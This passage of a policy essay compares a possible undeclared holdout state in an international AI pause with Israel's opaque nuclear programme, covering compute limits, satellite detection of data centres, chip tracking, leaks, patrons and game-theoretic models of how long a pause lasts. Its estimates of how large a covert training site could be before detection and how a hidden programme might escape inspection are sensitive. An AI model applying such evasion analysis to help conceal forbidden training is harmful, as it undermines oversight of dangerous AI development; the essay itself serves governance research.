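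Israel's pledge not to "introduce" nuclear weapons relies on a distinction between making a weapon and showing it. An AI pause could leave similar room for interpretation, because it would have to define a forbidden model. Most proposals do so by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a level above which nobody may train. Those levels run from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range, and one proposal sets a separate limit for further training of an existing model. A government could promise never to be the first to train a forbidden model while using its own definition of the term, as Rabin did with "introduce" in 1968.

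### Whether the capability pays while unused

A hidden bomb can deter as long as enemies believe it exists, and every government has known since Hiroshima what a bomb does. Nobody knows as well what an unseen AI model could do to an enemy, so a state would probably have to demonstrate one to frighten a rival. Most of a model's other benefits also come from using it, which leaves traces, such as a service sold to customers or damage that the victim of a cyberattack can examine.

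AI research is the main exception. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, WPXI reports. A model can therefore benefit its owner for months before anyone outside uses it. METR could make this estimate only because Anthropic had invited the review.

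Amodei's November essay tries to limit this kind of use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research qualifies for the exemption for safety work. A government with a secret model would have the same freedom, and it could also use the model to analyse intelligence, work it would not disclose anyway.

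A secret AI model loses its value faster than a secret bomb. The devices Israel assembled in 1967 would still frighten a neighbour, but ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are only six to seven months behind American ones. If a state kept a leading model secret for a year, its rivals would probably have a better one by then.

A working pause would make a holdout's lead last longer, since its competitors would have stopped, but it would also slow the holdout down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A smaller state would presumably depend on the leaders even more, and after a pause it would have little new to copy.

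### What outsiders could see

American officials could see the building site at Dimona from the air, and frontier AI training also needs large industrial sites. Researchers measure these sites in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps a third of that in real training. At that lower rate, a run of 10^27 operations, the highest limit in the proposals, would take about 350,000 H100s 100 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so the run would need some 450 megawatts, at least three times the estimated heat output of Dimona's reactor.

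Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They warn that this threshold rests on a single analysis. They also cannot rule out hidden sites up to ten times as large if the owners try to conceal them, though they think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide.

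Public evidence has been more useful for tracing the owners of AI chips than for finding the buildings that hold them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for the largest sites, so governments can presumably find more. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report these counts, think further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for.

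The same data centre can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and overhead images do not show which it is doing. In this respect a data centre would suit an undeclared holdout better than Dimona did. Israel passed Dimona off as a textile plant, but a data centre has an ordinary commercial purpose and needs no cover story.

Inspectors would have to look inside data centres to check how they are used. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, which required intrusive checks, and an article on the defence website War on the Rocks treats this as a warning for AI. It suggests that an agreement could require data centres to produce logs of their use, or rely on chips that certify what they have done without revealing commercial secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) judge that governments could verify rules on AI development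 in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes borrowing an IAEA practice in which inspectors check a building's design to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Such a check might have found the separation plant at Dimona, but Israel would have had to agree to it.

The visible signal will weaken as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a yearly increase of about 1.6 times in the computing that chips do per watt. At that rate, the 450-megawatt run would need about 280 megawatts on chips one year newer, and only 10 after about eight years. Better training methods also reduce the computing that a given ability requires. If, for illustration, they halved it every year, the two trends together would bring the run down to 10 megawatts in little more than three years.

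As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, a treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its limit to cover the same dangerous abilities. Each reduction would bring in smaller sites that are harder to find. A pause might slow improvements in chips and methods, but Koopmanschap and Barten did not study by how much.

Opacity depends on a programme being neither too visible nor too hidden. Israel's neighbours have known about Dimona since 1960 and can estimate what it has made. If nobody could find a state's forbidden data centre, the state would be keeping a secret, and other governments would have nothing to tolerate. Falling compute needs would at first make a suspected programme easier to deny, and could later leave other governments without grounds for suspicion.

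### Who would know

Israel's nuclear programme belongs to the state, which can censor the press and imprison people who leak. Private companies build frontier AI, and they can dismiss employees who leak but cannot jail them. Many of their employees also speak in public. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, include the chief scientists of two AI companies, OpenAI and Thinking Machines.

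Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as sources that could add confidence that no one is developing AI in secret, and they think governments could have these measures ready in less than a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including one group aimed at covert projects.

Companies that sell shares also have legal duties to disclose. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed the delay to its next model among the risks for investors, a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches, which distrusts the company, accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A listed company with a forbidden model would have to mislead its shareholders or get its government to exempt it from disclosure.

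A government could avoid these difficulties by running the project itself. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes Los Alamos, the town the United States built in 1943 to design the atomic bomb. The town appeared on no map, and its scientists used cover stories. The secrecy worked better against the American public than against the Soviet Union, which had spies in the laboratory. That would be enough for opacity, which does not depend on keeping rivals ignorant.

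A state AI project would face two further problems. Most of the experts now work for companies, and their departure would attract attention. Koopmanschap and Barten note that some proposals include monitoring where AI researchers work. A spy could also copy a trained model, which is a set of numbers in a file, whereas Vanunu could carry only photographs out of Dimona. AI Frontiers argues that protecting such files from foreign states would require security that nobody has yet achieved.

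A leak would not necessarily end the arrangement for an AI holdout, since Israel's arrangement survived the publication of Vanunu's photographs. But if the holdout were a company, its auditors, its shareholders and the courts could demand answers that no Israeli institution has been able to get about Dimona.

### A patron that supplies the chips

The United States and China are the most likely patrons of an AI holdout, since a pause would mean little without them and each has friendly states it might want to shield. The United States has more to offer or withhold because it controls exports of the most advanced chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that on 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain chips and servers. Nixon had similar leverage over Israel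 through Phantom jet sales but chose not to use it.

An AI patron would find it harder to claim that it was only looking away, because a state needs chips to train a model, whereas the Phantom jets the United States sold Israel did not make plutonium. Israel already had its reactor and separation plant when the NPT opened for signature, and it still runs the reactor. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a holdout that wanted to stay near the frontier would need new ones throughout the pause. A patron that kept selling them to a state it knew was breaking the limit would be doing what France did for Israel in the 1950s, but while a treaty prohibited it.

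The other great power would be watching too. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and private groups such as Epoch AI publish what they find, so a patron could not keep the evidence to itself. Its rival might expose the holdout to deny it an advantage, or stay quiet because it had a client of its own or feared that the pause would collapse. Washington and Beijing could discuss such a case privately through the incident channel agreed in September. Private candour between governments in 1969 helped Israel's opacity last, and it could do the same for an AI holdout.

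### What the design of a pause could settle

*How to Catch a GPU* leaves out what should happen after someone detects a violation. In Israel's case, the decision about how to respond mattered more than detection, because by 1969 American officials knew enough to act and Nixon chose not to. A treaty could take part of that decision away from governments by requiring an inspectorate to publish its findings. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest inspection system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors missed some serious violations. However, the strongest system against the spread of nuclear weapons covers only states that have accepted it, and Israel has not.

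The rules for outsiders would therefore matter as much as inspections. Such rules are workable because there are few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if members tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search only for chips that already existed when the treaty began. Yet only three of the eight proposals they compare include export controls on AI chips, and only one would restrict outsiders' access to members' cloud computing.

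An AI holdout could meet two of the conditions that let Israel stay undeclared, since it could choose not to release or announce its models and might find a patron. Israel's arsenal is valuable even when unused, but this is mostly not true of AI, except in research and intelligence. Keeping insiders silent would be very hard for private companies but possible for a state project. Whether outsiders could know about the programme without being able to prove it depends on where the treaty sets its limit, whether inspectors can enter data centres, and how fast compute needs fall. The closest match to Israel would be a government laboratory in an ally of Washington or Beijing that used its models only internally. It would need a steady supply of new chips, so its patron could end the arrangement much more easily than the United States could have disarmed Israel.

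## What tolerating an AI holdout would do to a pause

Nobody appears to have published an argument for or against tolerating an undeclared AI holdout. Writers on AI agreements discuss states that openly stay out and members that cheat in secret, but not a state outside the agreement whose programme everyone suspects and a leading member protects. Their models and draft treaties still help work out how such a holdout would affect an AI pause.

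### Ten members and a quiet eleventh state

Suppose ten states, including the United States and China, agree to stop training models above a fixed size and admit inspectors to their data centres. An eleventh state, allied to one of the two great powers, stays out. Its officials say only that it will not be the first to release a dangerous model. One of its government laboratories keeps training models about six months behind the best in the member states. The allied great power knows this, but it keeps selling the laboratory chips for "civil research" and declines to discuss what the eleventh state can do.

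How soon the laboratory catches up depends on how much it can copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes because less is left to copy. In the simplest version, the follower catches up with a halted leader in ln(1 + u) / d months, where d is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops.

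Gan's follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. In the simple version, copying therefore closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month and at first contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research. Gan does not consider weaker followers, but the same formula applies to them.

| The holdout's own research, compared with Gan's follower | Months to draw level with the paused members |
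|---|---|
| Equal | 12 |
| Half | 16 |
| A quarter | 21 |
| A tenth | 28 |

Even a laboratory with a tenth of the research speed would catch up in little more than two years. The figures are rough because Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from other forecasters' judgement. The formula also assumes that a follower needs no chips to copy, so it overstates how quickly a small holdout would catch up.

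Pulling ahead is much harder for a holdout than catching up, because it has nobody left to copy. At a constant speed, the strongest holdout in the table would need about 30 more months to build a lead as large as the gap it had closed, and the weakest would need about 25 years. Both would probably need less time, since more chips and better models speed up research.

### A quiet first year

In the first months, a member that suspects the eleventh state could accuse the patron in public, demand an exemption of its own, leave the pause, or carry on. Carrying on would harm it least. The laboratory is still behind, so it has nothing the members lack. An accusation without proof would anger a great power that may also supply the accuser's chips, and it could break up a pause that the accuser wants.

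Silence also makes the breach harder to imitate, because a company in a member state cannot easily ask its government for the same treatment as a programme that nobody admits exists. In the threshold example, where members leave as the number of acknowledged exceptions grows, an unacknowledged programme keeps that number at zero, so all ten members remain.

Quiet tolerance gives the patron time to bring its ally into the agreement. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists eight important states that stayed out of the NPT at first, including France, China, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Those five joined in the 1990s, and India, Israel and Pakistan never did. So patience can work, but the five took more than twenty years to join, and a patron may not use the time. Within five months of Nixon's meeting with Meir, his government had stopped asking Israel to sign.

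The harm would also be limited if the laboratory stayed small and stopped once it caught up with the members. How limited would depend on why they had paused. A small ally's laboratory would matter little if they mainly feared that a rival would gain a military advantage, but if they feared losing control of AI, any laboratory that went further would endanger everyone.

The second fear greatly changes the result in Gan's model. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. A 24-month pause by both lowers it to 7 per cent if the first country to reach the most advanced stage can end the danger from the other's programme, but only to 79 per cent if both programmes run to completion. Gan calls the model's inputs illustrative, and they start from a very pessimistic view of AI, but anyone who shares that view has little reason to think a tolerated holdout is harmless.

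Careful members would hedge in the meantime. They could declare their chips slowly, keep their training teams together and store the code for the next large run. None of this would necessarily break the agreement, and outsiders would find it hard to interpret. It would also let each member resume training sooner, which would make the others more nervous.

### After the holdout draws level

From the second year, members would bear the burden of a restraint that the holdout escaped, with inspectors in their data centres and their companies selling old models. Israel's exception costs other countries no revenue, because a nuclear arsenal earns none. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear analogy largely because AI is a general-purpose technology. A holdout that could not sell its best model openly could still use it to help its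 own firms, hospitals and weapons designers.

Sceptics of AI limits already make a similar complaint about China. NIPP, an American defence think tank, published an argument that China would cheat on any agreement while the United States and its allies, bound by their own courts, would comply. The author assumes China would cheat, but its intentions are not known. Still, companies in a member state would face legal penalties for breaking the limits while the holdout's laboratory would face none, and the companies' lobbyists would point this out.

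The patron's assurances would lose credibility faster than Washington's did over Israel. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons of its own and gained no bombs by tolerating Israel's. A patron that had paused its own AI training would gain a great deal from access to its ally's model, which it could copy as a file. The other great power would have to consider that the ally's laboratory might really be working for the patron. The patron could deny this, but the denial would be hard to believe while it also refused to admit that the laboratory existed.

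Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this could shorten a pause. At each review date, either country could resume training in secret. For the pause to hold, inspectors must be likely enough to find out in time, and inspections must cost each country less than it gains from the pause. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret programme would need 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, at about month 19 in Gan's example, sufficient inspection costs more than the pause is worth.

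Gan's model has no third country, but one can be added by changing the risks. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. If the holdout adds five percentage points to the risk when both pause, the minimum catch-up time rises from 6.9 to 9.8 months, and the pause can last only about eight months. If it also adds five points to the risk when one advances, the minimum is 7.4 months and the pause can last about 17 months.

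Both results assume that the holdout would not make an open race more dangerous, because it would be one more competitor. If it added as much danger to a race as to a pause, the pause would last slightly longer than without it, because racing would look worse. The payoffs are invented, so the numbers matter less than the reason behind them, which is that a holdout shortens a pause when it makes pausing less safe compared with racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which also models two competitors, has the related result that the more likely the leader is to lose a race, the worse a catastrophe must look before the leader prefers a pause.

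In the threshold example, silence is better than immediate acknowledgement only if the chance that it ends badly is below 30 per cent. If the chance of exposure were 10 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be 27 per cent after three years and 34 per cent after four. For an AI holdout, the yearly chance would probably rise as the model became more useful, since the government would be more tempted to use it where others could notice. Silence might therefore work for a pause of a year or two but not for one meant to last a decade.

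### Warheads stay still and models do not

Kristensen and Knight-Boyle estimated Israel's arsenal at about 90 warheads in both of their last two editions. Other governments have had decades to get used to an arsenal of roughly that size, and a few more warheads would hardly change what it can deter.

AI capability has been growing much faster. METR measures the length of the tasks that the best models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a little over four months for a stricter measure, in which models must succeed 80 per cent of the time. At these rates, the tasks become 8 to 17 times longer in a year. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring lengths above 16 hours, and the ability to complete longer tasks does not translate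 directly into military or economic power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing used for frontier training grows four- to fivefold a year, while the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Both estimates date from 2024 and describe past trends in a worldwide industry. If a tolerated state kept up that pace for a year while everyone else stood still, its models would be far ahead. It is unlikely to do so, because the pace depends on spending and research that a small state cannot match.

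They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach the limit in their draft, 10^24 operations. A holdout with a thousand such chips, costing about $31 million, would therefore reach that limit in about 12 days, but would need about 32 years to reach 10^27 operations, the highest proposed limit.

If better methods cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, the 32-year run would take a little over a year by the end of the third year. A single laboratory could not sustain that trend, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff between them. But it could hire some of the people a pause put out of work.

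The holdout's prospects also depend on whether the members keep developing AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, the United States and China would keep developing AI under inspection before pausing in 2035. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote the plan, estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would stay undetected and progress fast enough to win. A covert project would have to overtake competitors that were still advancing, whereas during a full halt it would only have to pass the level they had already reached.

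A reader of the project's blog objected that China could gain even from a covert project that never won, because the agreement would still slow the United States. That is a motive to join and cheat, but a patron could have a similar motive to shelter an ally. Openness could also help a covert project. In *AI 2040*, the scenario built on Plan A, members share their work, so researchers worldwide soon notice a breakthrough, and some worry that this will help hidden projects.

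A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still regain its lead. In Gan's model, a follower that trains secretly through a 36-month pause passes the halted leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, less than four months after it restarts. The leader recovers because it has far greater research capacity and the follower, once ahead, has no one to copy. So a holdout would likely keep widening its lead if it had many chips and the pause were long. A holdout with few chips would probably catch up with the paused models and then advance slowly.

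### How draft agreements treat non-members

MIRI's draft would leave a tolerated holdout much less room than the NPT left Israel. Members would refuse by default to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment for making them, and sales of other advanced chips would need authorisation. Non-members could still rent computing in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use, though Scher and colleagues note that members could ban that too. A patron that secretly sold chips to its ally would break a clear rule.

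Under Article I, members would also have to "assist, or not impede," reasonable measures to prevent such development in non-member states. Scher and colleagues made this duty stronger than the NPT's ban on helping others get nuclear weapons, and in a footnote they name Israel among the states that acquired them without signing the NPT. They argue that the world could not absorb such a failure with superintelligence, because a single system built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

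The draft also leaves less room for a formula like Israel's pledge on "introducing" nuclear weapons. Any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the government said about its aims. A holdout could still deny the training had happened, but it could not admit to the training and dispute that it was such an attempt.

A determined patron would still find gaps. The draft leaves "reasonable measures" undefined and encourages, but does not require, members to help detect programmes in non-member states. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on non-signatories. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which would decide by consensus, so either could block joint action against its ally.

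Neither great power could hide a holdout from the other, though, because the agreement's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both, and each would run its own intelligence effort. If one tolerated an ally that held out, the other could impose sanctions alone or threaten to leave. Tolerance would probably last only if the two governments agreed to overlook each other's allies. That trade would be more stable between them but worse for the other eight members, who would be keeping to limits that the two had agreed not to enforce on their allies.

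Scher and colleagues concede that no government is yet willing to sign such an agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises Plan A for treating Taiwan and other third parties as side issues rather than part of the central problem. The criticism applies less to MIRI's draft, which discusses Taiwan, but MIRI also expects American and Chinese influence to bring in most other countries. Washington's handling of Israel shows that a great power may choose not to use such influence.

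### Sabotage instead of tolerance

Some strategists would have states deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage the projects, an arrangement that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes. Hendrycks and colleagues called a version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The sabotage could escalate from hacking or corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories.

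These threats depend on what a state is building, so staying out of the treaty would not protect a holdout from them. Silence might even make an attack easier to get away with, as it did in Syria in 2007. A state that denied having a forbidden laboratory would struggle to demand redress for an attack on its computers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly concerns rival powers that can hurt each other directly. A small ally of one of them is a harder case, because sabotaging its projects could start a conflict between the two powers. Stability also requires each side to be able to see and disrupt the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable. An ally with a few thousand chips in a guarded building might be harder to hack than a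 company with thousands of employees.

By refusing to send replacement chips, a patron could achieve the same result more safely than with a missile strike. This would work slowly, because the laboratory would keep the chips it had.

### Three alternatives to silence

Members could instead offer a declared exception with a cap and inspections. The eleventh state would stay outside the agreement but promise not to train any model more capable than the best ones members had when the pause began. In return it would get chips, and inspectors would check how it used them. The deal would give it most of what it could gain by copying and stop it at the point where the danger grows.

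Taiwan already has a similar arrangement for nuclear technology. It is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for AI, given Taiwan's role in making chips.

In the threshold example, a declared exception would put the count at one, and three of the ten members would leave. It could also lead other countries to demand equal treatment, as Pakistan did after the American nuclear deal with India. The best protection would be to offer the same terms to any non-member that accepted the cap and inspections. In Franck's terms, such an exception would be coherent because it would rest on a general principle. A holdout that wanted its laboratory for military purposes would probably refuse, but its patron would then have a clear reason to cut off the chip supply.

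A patron that insisted on silence could still set an expiry date by privately telling its ally that chip sales would end after, say, nine months unless the ally let inspectors in. Even the strongest holdout in the table of catch-up times needs 12 months to draw level, so the deadline would fall before the exception became valuable. The 1969 understanding is a discouraging precedent because its one dated promise, on missiles, lapsed. Other members also could not check a private deadline.

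Members could set an expiry date on the pause. Gan suggests an earlier scheduled restart as one way to handle shrinking catch-up times. Members would then know the longest period they could be exploited, and the patron would need their consent to extend the pause. Egypt and its allies gave up this kind of leverage in 1995, when the NPT became permanent. But a short pause may not leave enough time for the safety research that justified it.

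A membership threshold would keep the limits from binding until enough states had joined. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of consumption. For AI, the natural measure would be the share of advanced chips in members' territory. The patron would then have a reason to bring its ally in, since the limits would not bind its rivals until the threshold was met.

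Setting the threshold too high would give each holdout a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Israel, the United States, China, Egypt and Iran are among those that have signed but not ratified, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. A lower threshold, such as 90 per cent of advanced chips, would avoid this but could leave out the small laboratory in the scenario. While governments waited for enough members, all of them could go on training larger models.
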